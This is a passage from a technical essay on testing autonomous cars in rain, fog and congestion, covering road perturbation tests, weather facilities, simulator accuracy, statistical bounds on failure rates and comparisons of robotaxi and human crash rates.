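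*Causal Scene Narration* (2026) describes such a response. After an alarm, a simpler controller cuts the speed by 40%, stops changing lanes and follows the car ahead at 5 metres. The alarm conditions never occurred in the paper's benchmark, so the response remains untested. The 5-metre gap also looks too short. With the same braking values as before, the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) formula requires a gap of about 7 metres on a dry road for a car that has slowed from 50 to 30 km/h, and 12.5 metres in rain if only the rear car loses grip.

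A stronger response is to hand control to another program. *Argus* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) predicts whether following the planned path would make the car hit something or run a stop signal within the next three seconds. If enough recent plans are hazardous, a rule-based driver takes over until there is an unbroken series of safe plans. In CARLA tests with three driving models, this prevented 64% of violations.

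The fallback needs information that isn't degraded by the weather. When Argus builds its picture of the road from the same cameras as the driving model, fog can hide the same vehicle from both. Argus also treats a car as stalled if it stays stopped away from a stop signal. This would include a car that had correctly stopped in fog, so the rule needs an exception for cars in a minimal risk condition.

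The car should respond as soon as fog exceeds the limits of its operational design domain (ODD), even if its explanations have not changed. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) cites the ISO requirement that the system start a minimal risk manoeuvre at the boundary or hand over to a person who is ready to drive. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that the manoeuvre might itself provoke a collision. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a system that checks a recovery path before following it and brakes if no path passes the check. A new hazard can also interrupt the manoeuvre and make the car brake or plan again.

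None of the explanation monitors has yet controlled a car, even in simulation. A tester could evaluate one by driving the same foggy routes with the alarm disconnected, with it connected, and with the same number of alarms raised at random. If random alarms prevent as many collisions as real ones, the benefit comes from driving more slowly, and a lower speed limit in fog would work as well without using the explanations.

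## Repeating the tests on a real car

Testing on a real car avoids the limitations of recordings and simulators, but it is slow and risky, so testers have to choose which conditions to try on the road. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) examined how well tests on recordings guide that choice.

### Three stages

They took a set of 72 perturbations through three stages:

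1. They added each perturbation to a recorded drive and compared the driving system's output with its output on the clean recording.
2. They replayed recorded data on the car's own computers and added the perturbation as the data streamed in, to check that the software could keep up.
3. They drove the car and added the perturbation to the live sensor data, so the system had to drive with the altered data.

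The car was a Volkswagen Passat with cameras and lidar. It drove at a fixed 20 km/h on a 450-metre public street with three bends, where parked cars partly blocked the lane. The street had no lane markings, junctions or pedestrian crossings.

They tested two driving systems. One was a small network that turns camera images into steering commands, trained on 150 drives along the same street. The other was Autoware Mini, a modular system that groups lidar points into boxes around obstacles and plans a path past them. An engineer can inspect the boxes, but neither system produces explanations in words.

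The paper describes 41 camera and 31 lidar perturbations, but gives several camera results as fractions of 42. Its results table lists 41 camera perturbations, which fits the total of 72.

### Which perturbations ran fast enough

The cameras delivered 30 images a second and the lidar five scans, so a perturbation had to take less than 33 milliseconds per image or 200 milliseconds per scan. Five camera perturbations and 11 lidar perturbations were too slow, which left 36 for the cameras and 20 for the lidar in the street tests.

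Many of the excluded perturbations were weather effects. Adding fog to a camera image took 288 milliseconds and adding rain took up to 138, so the camera network never drove in synthetic fog or rain. Two detailed models of snow in lidar data took 22 and 36 seconds per scan. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore wrote simpler lidar versions of fog, rain and snow, which delete more of the distant points and take less than 4 milliseconds.

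The simpler versions gave different results from the detailed ones. The lidar system kept 77% of its detections in the simple fog and 88% to 95% in two detailed versions. The street results apply only to the simple fog, and the study doesn't show which version is closest to real fog.

### What happened on the street

The tests of each perturbation began at the highest severity and moved to a lower one after every failure. Fifteen of the 36 camera perturbations caused at least one failure. At the highest severity, five made the steering too erratic for the run to start properly, five made the car turn too sharply, two made it turn too little in a bend, and three led to a collision with an obstacle.

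The lidar system did worse, failing under 16 of 20 perturbations. All 16 led to at least one collision, and 30 of the 36 failed runs ended in a collision. The simple fog and rain caused failures at all three severities.

The table compares the camera network's error on recordings with its driving. The error is the mean squared difference in steering-wheel angle, in radians squared, at the severity where it was largest. An error of 0.10 corresponds to a typical difference of 18 degrees, and 1.88 to 79 degrees.

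| Perturbation | Error on recordings | Street run at the highest severity |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes | 5.78 | Steering too erratic to start |
| Raindrops | 1.88 | Finished |
| Evened-out brightness | 1.30 | Finished |
| Glass blur | 0.50 | Turned too sharply |
| Pixelation | 0.39 | Turned too sharply after 72% of the route |
| High-pass filter | 0.10 | Hit an obstacle after 96% of the route |

The lidar results contain similar mismatches. Deleting points at random reduced the system's detections on the recording by 26%, but the car still finished at the highest severity. Impulse noise reduced detections by less than 4%, yet the car failed at every severity.

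Overall, the camera network's error on recordings had a rank correlation of 0.56 with failure on the street. For the lidar system, the correlation between lost detections and failure was 0.40. Lambertenghi and colleagues also report that none of the five worst camera cases on recordings were among the five worst on the street. This is weaker evidence of a mismatch than it seems, because they apparently drove each severity once. Each case therefore either failed or didn't, and any "worst five" on the street is an arbitrary pick from more than 30 equal failures.

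The results table lists 36 camera perturbations that ran fast enough to use while driving. The six with the largest average error on recordings all caused failures on the street, as did nine of the other 30. A very large error on recordings was therefore a reliable warning, but a smaller error did not guarantee safety.

### How small errors grow

If a perturbation makes the car point 2 degrees too far to the right at 20 km/h, the car drifts sideways about 0.2 metres every second, or 1 metre in five seconds. This error can't build up on a recording, but on the street the next image comes from a car that is now closer to the parked vehicles, a view that may have been rare in training.

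The lidar system probably failed for another reason too. Lambertenghi and colleagues saw parked vehicles briefly disappear from its detections. When a parked car is missing from the detections, the planner may choose a path through that space and then have to change it when the car is detected again. Repeated changes can keep the planner from settling on any path.

An average detection rate doesn't show whether missed detections are consecutive. If the system detects a car in 95% of 640 scans, the 32 missed scans could be isolated, or they could form a single gap of 6.4 seconds, in which the test car travels 36 metres. The paper reports that the system detected at least 94% of vehicles within 5 metres, but this figure covers only successful runs. Flickering detections are therefore a plausible but unproven explanation for the failures. A tester can check this by logging how long each obstacle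 goes undetected just before a failure.

The failures also clustered in a few places. Many camera failures happened around the bends in the middle of the route, and most lidar collisions happened at one spot near the start. A different street might therefore have produced a different list of harmful perturbations.

### Training on perturbed data

Lambertenghi and colleagues then fine-tuned the camera network on its original images plus one randomly perturbed copy of each. They drove the car along the whole street with the original and fine-tuned networks alternately, three times each in every physical condition. The table shows how many of the three runs each network finished.

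| | Original | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | 3 | 3 |
| Wet road | 1 | 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 | 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 | 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 | 3 |

Across the four difficult conditions, the fine-tuned network finished all 12 of its runs and the original finished 1 of 12. That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence from the three runs in any single condition is much weaker, because a car that fails half its drives would still finish three in a row one time in eight.

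The perturbations may not account for all of the improvement, because the fine-tuned network also trained on about twice as many images. Its average sideways deviation was 14% smaller even in normal conditions. A third network, trained on as many images as the fine-tuned one but without perturbations, would show how much of the gain came from the extra training. All the training and testing took place on one street.

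The synthetic perturbations predicted the original network's failure in real glare, but not its failure with real raindrops. It finished with synthetic raindrops even at the highest severity, but failed all three runs with real ones. The synthetic test used a shorter part of the street, so the comparison isn't exact, but a tester who relied on that test would have wrongly concluded that the network could cope with a wet windscreen.

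### What one quiet street leaves out

Because the speed was fixed, the study couldn't show whether either system would slow down in bad weather. At 20 km/h, a car also has more time to recover than in normal city driving. *AAA research reveals that heavy rain often defeats ADAS functions* (Butcher, 2021) describes the American Automobile Association's (AAA) closed-course tests of automatic emergency braking. In simulated rain, the cars hit the target in 17% of runs at 40 km/h and 33% at 56 km/h. Collisions may be more frequent in real rain, because the simulated rain covered only the windscreen and left the road dry, as autoevolution's *AAA Study Shows Why Relying on ADAS Systems Can Be Tricky* explains.

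The street had no dense traffic either. Testers can add it more safely by putting a real car among virtual vehicles. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) describes this method at Mcity, a test track in Michigan. A Lincoln MKZ drove alone on the track while its software received data about simulated vehicles that reacted to the car. The paper reports that the car had a variety of virtual crashes, consistent with its simulation results. A tester could use the same method for a congested merge and wet the track to reduce grip.

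Few tests have let a model that works in words control a real car. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) had four general-purpose vision-language models drive a Toyota Corolla slowly around a course of cones in a car park. The car could keep moving while a model was still computing its next command. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished on its second attempt, and no other attempt by any model got past half the course. The study tested the models' driving and not their explanations, but it shows that any road test of such a model has to include response time.

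### Rain and fog on demand

Weather facilities let a tester repeat a test with real water on real sensors. The AVL weather hall at Roding in Germany can produce 120 millimetres of rain an hour, fog with about 7 metres of visibility, and darkness, according to CCAM's article on a European research project, *ROADVIEW Advances Automated Driving in Rain, Fog and Snow*. ADAC, the German motoring club, tested emergency braking in an AVL hall by driving cars at a constant 30 km/h towards a stationary dummy car and a crossing dummy pedestrian, several times each, according to 4activeSystems' *ADAC Tests Emergency Braking Assist Systems in Rain and Fog*.

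The speed in such a test has to suit the visibility. With 7 metres of visibility and a half-second delay before braking, the stopping-distance formula gives a highest safe speed of 25 km/h on a dry floor and about 20 km/h on a wet one. A camera-only car that has to approach at 30 km/h would hit the dummy however good its software was. To find out whether the car adapts its speed to the visibility, the tester has to let it choose its own speed.

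A test facility's rain setting doesn't reliably indicate how much rain falls on the car. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from two European facilities. At a setting of 50 millimetres an hour, the outdoor site CARISSMA produced 31.2 on average, and the PAVIN hall produced 39. Two laboratories could therefore report the same test even though one car drove through a quarter more rain than the other.

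Drop size matters too. In one study that Xia and colleagues cite, the number of lidar points on a target fell as the rain setting rose, then partly recovered at the highest setting. The study attributed this to different nozzles, which had changed the drops and the spray pattern. Xia and colleagues measured their own rain at 45 points in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 metres and found it uneven. They recommend choosing a line through the rain and describing the test by the natural rainfall that best matches the rain along that line.

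Another drawback of a short stretch of artificial rain is that it can't reproduce the loss of distant points, though it can test the effect of water on the lens. A laser pulse that travels 50 metres through a real storm meets rain all the way, but a 7-metre spray covers only about a seventh of that distance. The outdoor track at CARISSMA allows longer distances. *REHEARSE-3D* (2025) describes recordings made there under sprinklers with targets 10 to 112 metres away, along with measurements of rain intensity, drop size, wind and visibility. A tester can use such recordings to check a synthetic rain formula before relying on it.

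Standard safety ratings are also starting to include harder conditions. Perez explains in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP* that the European car-safety programme added "robustness layers" to its 2026 collision-avoidance tests because a car that scores well by day may do much worse at night.

### How well simulation predicts the road

A simulator can miss real failures or produce failures that don't occur in reality. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls the first error false confidence and the second a false alarm. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) found both errors in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*. They drove a small model car around indoor tracks and repeated the runs in three partly or fully simulated versions. The table shows failed runs.

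| | Real car, real sensor data | Simulation only | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, virtual objects added to real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, obstacles on and after a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar system, obstacles on and after a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

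Adding virtual objects to real sensor data reproduced the real failure counts in every case. When the lidar system received the true positions of the obstacles, it finished all its runs both in reality and in simulation, so the simulator had not revealed a perception problem. There were few runs, and a toy car has different physics from a full-size car, but the results favour altering real sensor data over replacing it.

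"Vehicle-in-the-loop" means different things in the two studies. In the model-car study, it means a real car driving on simulated sensor data, and in the Passat study, a real car driving on real data with a perturbation added. Because a test's label doesn't show which parts were real, a reader judging a claim of reliability needs to check the road, the traffic, the sensor data and the car separately.

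Agreement also depends on what the tester compares. *RealEngine* (2025) reports that scores for paths planned from real sensor data and from its rebuilt scenes differed by about 1%. This is encouraging for the rebuilt images, but the test was open-loop, so it left out the feedback that turned small errors into failures on the street.

In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) tested whether errors on recorded data identify the better of two models. They compared 82 variants of one driving model in CARLA. The best existing error measure had a correlation of about 0.61 with the driving score. Giving more weight to errors where a model's output was uncertain raised this to 0.69. They measured uncertainty by running the model several times on the same input, switching off random parts of the model each time, and recording how much its output varied.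 But on a radio-controlled car driving a longer outdoor route, the ordinary error in steering and throttle predicted the driving score better than the weighted error.

### Combining simulated and real drives

When simulation and road results agree closely, a tester can use many simulated drives to make an estimate from a few real ones more precise. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, did this with NVIDIA's road data. They rebuilt each real drive in a simulator to get pairs of results, then simulated further recorded scenes. Their estimate of the real average is

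$$\hat{\mu} = \bar{F} - \beta\left(\bar{G}_{\text{paired}} - \bar{G}_{\text{extra}}\right)$$

Here $\bar{F}$ is the average result on the road, $\bar{G}_{\text{paired}}$ is the average for the same drives in simulation, and $\bar{G}_{\text{extra}}$ is the average for the additional simulated scenes. The factor $\beta$ depends on how closely the road and simulated results vary together. If the simulated results are better for the paired drives than for the additional scenes, the road drives were probably easier than usual, and the formula corrects for that.

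At intersections, the car's closest distance to another vehicle averaged 10.6 metres over 138 real events. With 781 additional simulated events, the estimate fell to 9.6 metres. With the best choice of $\beta$, the share of the original variance that remains is

$$1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2$$

for $n$ real events, $k$ additional simulated ones and a correlation of $\rho$ between the paired results. In this case $\rho$ was 0.995, and the measured variance fell by 83%. Real driving alone would have needed about 807 events for the same precision. If $\rho$ had been 0.5, the formula gives a reduction of only 21%.

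For a rainy city, the tester would have to measure that correlation on pairs of real and simulated drives in rain, because a simulator that matches the road in dry weather may not match it in rain. The method also estimates averages rather than rare events, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge, so an accurate estimate of the average distance to other vehicles doesn't show how often the car will hit one.

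### What to carry from stage to stage

In the car, the tester should try the perturbations that caused the largest errors in the recorded tests and a random sample of the rest. In the Passat study, nine of the 30 camera perturbations outside the worst six caused failures, so a random sample of ten would have contained about three of them. For a model with written reasoning, the tester should also try cases in which the explanation changed but the path didn't.

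The tester should keep the exact version of each perturbation that ran fast enough in the replay stage. If that version is simplified, the tester should repeat the recorded tests with it so that both stages use the same perturbation, such as the same kind of fog. A VLA also needs its own timing check on the car's computer, during which the tester should count how many plans come with an explanation.

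After the live drives, the tester should load the raw and altered sensor data, any text, the planned path and the position of each failure into the simulator. The tester can then rebuild the bend where the car failed and run the same perturbation. If the simulated car gets through, the simulator is missing something that matters in that condition, and the other tests the car passed there in the same weather need to be checked on the road. The tester can also use the saved data to edit the model's explanation and measure whether the path would have changed, without giving the model a false explanation while it drives a real car.

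## Deciding how much evidence is enough

Recordings, simulators and road tests all produce counts of successes and failures, and a tester has to decide whether there are enough of them. The number that come from the condition being tested matters more than the total. A million miles without a failure is little evidence that a car can handle heavy rain if few of those miles were driven in it.

### What an overall rate hides

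Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), a company post on two crash-risk studies, gives a real example of pooling. Human drivers cover 1.5% of their miles between midnight and 4 a.m., but their crash rate then is roughly two to six times the average, depending on the place and the day. At four times the average rate, those hours would account for 6% of crashes. If the night-time risk then doubled, the overall rate would rise by 6%, which a tester could easily mistake for chance.

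### The rule of three

A car that has driven $n$ miles in some condition without a failure could still have a failure rate above zero. If the true rate is $p$ per mile, the chance of $n$ clean miles is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The table applies this to one million failure-free miles, assuming 2% were in heavy rain and 10% of those were also in dense traffic.

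| | Miles driven | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 1,000,000 | one per 333,000 miles |
| Heavy rain | 20,000 | one per 6,700 miles |
| Heavy rain in dense traffic | 2,000 | one per 670 miles |

The car would need to drive a million clean miles in heavy rain to lower the heavy-rain bound to one per 333,000 miles. Heavy rain makes up 2% of all driving, so that means 50 million miles in total.

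The rule works for explanations too. If a tester checks 60 explanations in fog and finds none false, the true share of false ones could still be 5%.

The calculation assumes that the miles are independent and typical of driving in service, and that the software stays the same. Twenty thousand miles on one street during one wet week are weaker evidence than the bound suggests. A software update partway through can make the earlier miles irrelevant.

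It takes far fewer miles to identify a poor system. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* reports 0.00301 crashes per mile, or one per 332 miles, for Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. Such a system would have about a 0.2% chance of driving 2,000 miles without a crash. The paper reports that this crash rate is about 1,000 times that of human drivers, which implies about three crashes per million miles for people. A million miles without a crash is therefore just enough to show that a system crashes no more often than a person does, and only on average over all conditions.

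The expected number of failures is also uncertain when only a few have been observed. Two observed failures are compatible with an expected number from 0.24 to 7.2, according to the exact Poisson method, which Waymo uses for its crash rates.

### Seventy per cent on 76 routes

Simulated tests usually have enough failures to estimate a success rate, but the estimate can be rough. For a success rate $s$ on $n$ routes, the 95% margin is approximately

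$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

WZPlanner used 76 routes for each weather setting. With 70% success on that many routes, the margin of error is 10 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 60% to 80%.

Comparing two settings makes the uncertainty larger. Suppose a model completes 53 of the 76 routes on a clear day and 43 in fog, a drop of 13 percentage points. If the tester treats these as separate samples, the margin of error on the drop is 15 points, so fog may have had no effect.

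Because the routes are the same, the tester can instead count those on which the result changed. If fog had no effect, about as many routes should change from success to failure as the other way. Here are two models that both went from 53 successes to 43:

| | Succeeded only on the clear day | Succeeded only in fog | Chance of a split at least this uneven without a fog effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 12 | 2 | 1.3% |
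| Model B | 23 | 13 | 13% |

Model A's results are fairly good evidence that fog made its driving worse. Model B failed many routes in fog that it had completed in clear weather, but it also completed many that it had failed, so its net loss of ten routes could be due to chance. Readers can't tell these cases apart from a pair of success rates, so testers should publish the result for each route.

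Repeating every route with three random seeds gives 228 runs, and treating them as independent would cut the margin on a 70% success rate from 10 points to 6. That is too optimistic, because a model that fails on a difficult bend once will often fail there again. If $r$ is the correlation between runs on the same route and $m$ is the number of runs per route, the runs are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)r}$$

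independent ones. With $r = 0.5$, the 228 runs are worth 114, and the margin is 8 points. Even a thousand seeds per route would only bring it down to 7. Seeds reduce the noise on each route, but only more routes reduce the uncertainty about roads that the tester didn't choose.

Sahu and colleagues treated road layouts, rather than individual runs, as the sample when they compared BoundaryFormer++ with SimLingo on 208 of their runs per model. They randomly drew 64 layouts, with repeats allowed, kept all the weather runs of each layout together, and recalculated the difference in driving score. Over 10,000 such draws, the lidar version of BoundaryFormer++ led by an average of 5.0 points, with a 95% interval from −2.9 to 13.0. Because the interval includes zero, these runs don't establish that it scores higher than SimLingo.

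Testing many conditions raises the chance of a false positive. If a tester compares ten conditions with clear weather and none of them has any effect, the chance that at least one appears significant at the 5% level is 40%, assuming independent tests. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each result needs a probability below 0.5%. Model A's 1.3% would no longer count as significant. The same correction raises the 3 in the rule of three to 5.3 if ten bounds must all hold together with 95% confidence.

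A tester can reduce the number of runs needed by choosing one main comparison before testing begins, such as heavy rain against dry weather, and treating the other comparisons as exploratory.

### Getting more from fewer drives

One way to reduce the number of runs is to oversample dangerous situations and then reweight the results. Each run gets a weight equal to how often its situation occurs in service, $p(x)$, divided by how often it occurs in the test, $q(x)$:

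$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}F_i$$

Here $F_i$ is 1 if run $i$ ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in one of every 10,000 junction crossings in real traffic, and the tester raises this to one in every two test runs. A run with a pedestrian gets a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. If 25 of 1,000 runs end in a crash and all 25 involve the pedestrian, the estimated crash rate is 25 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or five crashes per million crossings. Observing 25 crashes without oversampling would take about five million crossings.

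The estimate covers only the hazard that the tester made more frequent. The other 500 runs had no pedestrian and no crash, so by the rule of three their crash rate could be as high as 0.6%, over a thousand times the estimate. The method also assumes that the tester knows how often pedestrians step out. If they step out twice as often as assumed, the true crash rate from this hazard is twice the estimate. People may hurry across more often in rain, so a frequency measured in dry weather may not apply.

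A second option is to search for failures. The search program changes a scene after each run, for example by moving a parked van or thickening the fog, to bring the car closer to a crash. Suppose it finds 40 crashes in 500 runs. That 8% depends on how well the program searches, since a better program would find more crashes with the same car. A search that finds no crashes doesn't give a rule-of-three bound either, because its runs aren't a random sample of the car's normal driving.

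To estimate a crash rate from a search, the tester has to work out what the failures have in common and how often those conditions occur on the road. If all 40 crashes involved a stopped vehicle just beyond a bend with less than 40 metres of visibility, the tester could run random variations of that situation. Suppose the car crashes in half of them and traffic records show one such encounter per 50,000 miles. This hazard then causes about one crash per 100,000 miles. The total crash rate is at least that high, and higher if the search missed other hazards.

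*Behavioral Safety Assessment, Part II* reports a crash rate separately from newly found unsafe scenarios. A developer can use the scenarios to fix the software, but needs the crash rate to judge whether the fixes were enough. The paper also reports that Autoware.Universe had 6 of the 14 driving competencies tested.

Luo and colleagues' method of combining simulated and real drives is little help with crashes in heavy rain, because there may be no real crashes to correlate with the simulated ones. The tester can use near misses instead, but must then assume that the same share of near misses turn into crashes in heavy rain as in conditions where both have been common enough to count.

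Another approach is to discount simulated miles. Suppose a car has driven 20,000 miles in heavy rain on the road and 100,000 in simulation, all without a failure. If the tester counts a simulated mile as a tenth of a real one, the total is 30,000 miles, and the bound improves from one failure per 6,700 miles to one per 10,000. The discount strongly affects this result, and it should come from comparing simulated driving in rain with real driving in rain. If the simulated rain doesn't wet the road, those miles are almost worthless as evidence about braking.

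### Comparing a fleet with human drivers

A robotaxi fleet can eventually drive enough miles to allow a comparison between its crash rate and that of human drivers. The calculation is only a ratio of the two rates, but making the crashes and miles comparable takes a lot of work.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that insurers fund. The researchers started with 977 incidents that companies had reported to the federal government from mid-2021 to 2024. They removed incidents that happened in parking areas or during manual driving, along with events that weren't really crashes, which left 736. They then read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 159 incidents met that test, 64 of them involving Waymo cars without a human driver.

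Those cars had driven about 50 million miles, so their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same metropolitan areas, excluding freeways, had a rate of 4.06. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%.

Differences between cities have little effect on this pooled comparison, even though Waymo drove more than half its miles in Phoenix and human drivers drove less than half of theirs there. Applying each city's human crash rate to Waymo's miles in that city gives about 192 expected crashes, and Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer. Waymo's crash rate ranged from 76% below the human rate in Phoenix to 3% above it in Austin, but the Austin figure is based on two crashes and provides almost no evidence.

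In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, a peer-reviewed Waymo study, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues also matched the hour and day of the week. They combined crash records with traffic volumes to estimate when people drive. People who drove at the same places and times as the fleet would have crashed 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average driver, depending on crash severity. Over 127 million miles, the fleet had 82% fewer injury crashes than this adjusted benchmark (interval 77% to 88%).

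Waymo's latest figures, which cover 271.3 million miles through June 2026, show 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its fleet and 3.77 for human drivers. The fleet's rate is again 82% lower. Waymo acknowledges that deaths are still too rare for a direct comparison.

| | Teoh and colleagues | Scanlon and colleagues | Waymo's latest figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles (millions) | 50 | 127 | 271.3 |
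| Crashes counted | Police-reportable | Any injury | Any injury |
| Fleet's rate compared with people's | 68% lower | 82% lower | 82% lower |
| Same locations? | Same metropolitan areas | Yes | Yes, weighted by where the fleet drives |
| Same hours? | No | Yes | No |
| Same weather? | No | No | No |
| Same congestion? | No | Only through hour and place | Only through place |
| Peer review | Submitted | Accepted | Methods published in reviewed papers |

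The human crash rate depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues give 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo gives 6.71. Teoh and colleagues included Oakland and other surrounding areas and counted only crashes that the police recorded. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets where its cars drive and adds an estimate for unreported crashes. The fleet's rate is much lower than the human rate in both comparisons, by 76% and 90%, but combining the fleet's rate from one source with the human rate from the other would give a meaningless result.

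A simpler mistake is to compare the number of crashes with the number of vehicles in crashes. Two human-driven cars that hit each other count as one crash but two crashed vehicles. In the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet's records count its own vehicles, so the right benchmark is the rate of crashed vehicles. The RAVE checklist, a set of research practices for such comparisons, includes warnings about problems of this kind. According to Waymo, it is becoming an international standard.

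Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Several methods agree, so a large overall benefit is hard to dispute, but the evidence covers only one company. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that US rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and that only Waymo publishes enough data to calculate a crash rate.

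### Weather and congestion in the comparisons

None of these comparisons matches weather directly. Waymo argues that comparing driving in the same locations accounts for many driving conditions, and notes that its cities have no appreciable snowfall. For rain, the argument holds only if the fleet drives as large a share of its miles in rain as people do, and a fleet that stops in storms drives a smaller share.

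Leaving out storms probably has a small effect on the overall figure. Suppose people have 4 crashes per million miles in ordinary weather and 12 in storms, with 3% of their miles in storms. Their overall rate is 4.24. A fleet that drives exactly like people but stays parked in storms has a rate of 4, so it looks 6% safer. Missing storms can't explain a reduction of 82%, but the comparison provides no evidence about how the fleet would drive in a storm.

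The crash records can't fill this gap. Teoh and colleagues found that 2 of Waymo's 64 crashes (3%) happened on wet roads, compared with 5% of human drivers' crashes. They warn that these shares don't show relative risk, because nobody has published the miles driven in each type of weather. Even with that mileage, two crashes would be too few to estimate a rate precisely. If 3% of the fleet's driving had been on wet roads, its wet-road rate could have been anywhere from 0.16 to 4.8 crashes per million miles, and the upper end is above the average human rate.

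Congestion has a similar problem. Matching the hour and place makes the traffic more comparable, but a robotaxi that picks people up outside a theatre may spend longer in queues than other cars on the same street. Waymo's latest figures use the eleven crash types from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). The injury crash rate was 96% below the human benchmark for crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% below it for front-to-rear crashes. Rear-end crashes are common in queues, so Waymo's advantage may be smaller in congestion, though the data don't record traffic density. In the rear-end crashes in the IIHS data, the Waymo car was nearly always the one hit.

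Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a method that could work without the missing mileage data. It divides the number of times a group of cars hits somebody else by the number of times those cars are hit from behind, which serves as a measure of how much they drive. The ratio is 1 by definition for human drivers. For driverless cars in fairly serious rear-end crashes, it was 0.12, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.23. Calculating the ratio only for crashes in rain would show whether the advantage persists in rain. This would need many more rain crashes than exist now, and it would fail if the cars braked abruptly in rain and so got hit more often.

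Jang also found that the federal data can mislead. The obvious filter for cars with no operator leaves 455 Waymo incidents and one from another company, because Cruise coded its driverless cars differently. Towing is a poor sign of severity because companies tow even lightly damaged cars if they can't resume driving by themselves. About half of the driverless cars in crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure.

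Light may matter too. Jang cites a 2024 study by Abdel-Aty and Ding that compared crashes under matched conditions and found automated vehicles 5.25 times as likely as human-driven ones to crash at dawn or dusk. The study included both driverless cars and driver-assistance systems, so it isn't good evidence about current robotaxis. IIHS counts dawn and dusk as light, so its comparison couldn't have shown this effect.

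### What standards and regulators ask for

ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a working camera can't pick out a pedestrian in fog. Developers have to identify the conditions that trigger such hazards, set a criterion for acceptable risk, and gather evidence that the system meets it, including evidence about hazards they haven't identified. The standard doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable or how many miles to test. Outsiders therefore learn little from a claim of conformity unless they know which figures the developer chose for conditions such as rain.

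ISO 34502, also from 2022, describes how to build a safety evaluation from scenarios. It groups hazards into disturbances to traffic (such as a cut-in), perception (glare) and vehicle control (a slippery road). But it is written for limited-access highways, so a developer who cites it for a city robotaxi has to justify extending it to junctions, cyclists and double-parked vans.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals with the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It covers requirements for the model and its data, testing, the safety argument and monitoring after release. A PAS is a provisional document, which ISO must later renew, turn into a full standard or withdraw.

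These ISO documents are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. By contrast, countries that apply the UN regulation on automated driving systems can make approval depend on it. The UN adopted it in 2026, but such regulations usually take at least six months to enter into force, so probably no system has been approved under it yet. The regulation combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and safety case with track tests, road tests and reporting from cars in service. The safety case has to cover the whole operational design domain (ODD), so if the ODD includes heavy rain, an assessor has grounds to ask for results in those conditions.

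None of the four documents sets a test for whether a driving model's explanations are faithful. ISO/PAS 8800 comes closest, since it says explainability can support a safety argument. A developer could satisfy all four without ever editing an explanation to see whether the path changes. An assessor who receives written reasoning as evidence will have to request that test separately.

### A checklist for a claim of reliability

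The questions below apply to a claim such as "the car drives reliably in heavy rain". The claim has no statistical support without answers to the second and third questions, however many miles the company has driven.

1. What are the limits of the condition in numbers, such as millimetres of rain per hour, metres of visibility or vehicles per kilometre, and do they lie inside the ODD?
2. How many miles or runs took place in that condition, on how many different roads, and with which software version?
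3. How many failures occurred there, and what is the 95% interval? If there were none, is 3 divided by the number of trials low enough?
4. Did the tester define failure and choose the main comparison before the runs? How many other comparisons did the tester make?
5. Did the car drive the same routes in clear weather, and on how many did the result change in each direction?
6. Which runs or hours are missing? Did the fleet stop for storms, or did the tester drop runs that crashed the simulator?
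7. If the tester oversampled dangerous cases, where do the real-world frequencies come from, and does the conclusion survive if they are wrong by a factor of two?
8. If some of the evidence is simulated, has anyone compared the simulator with real driving in this condition, including grip and the behaviour of other drivers?
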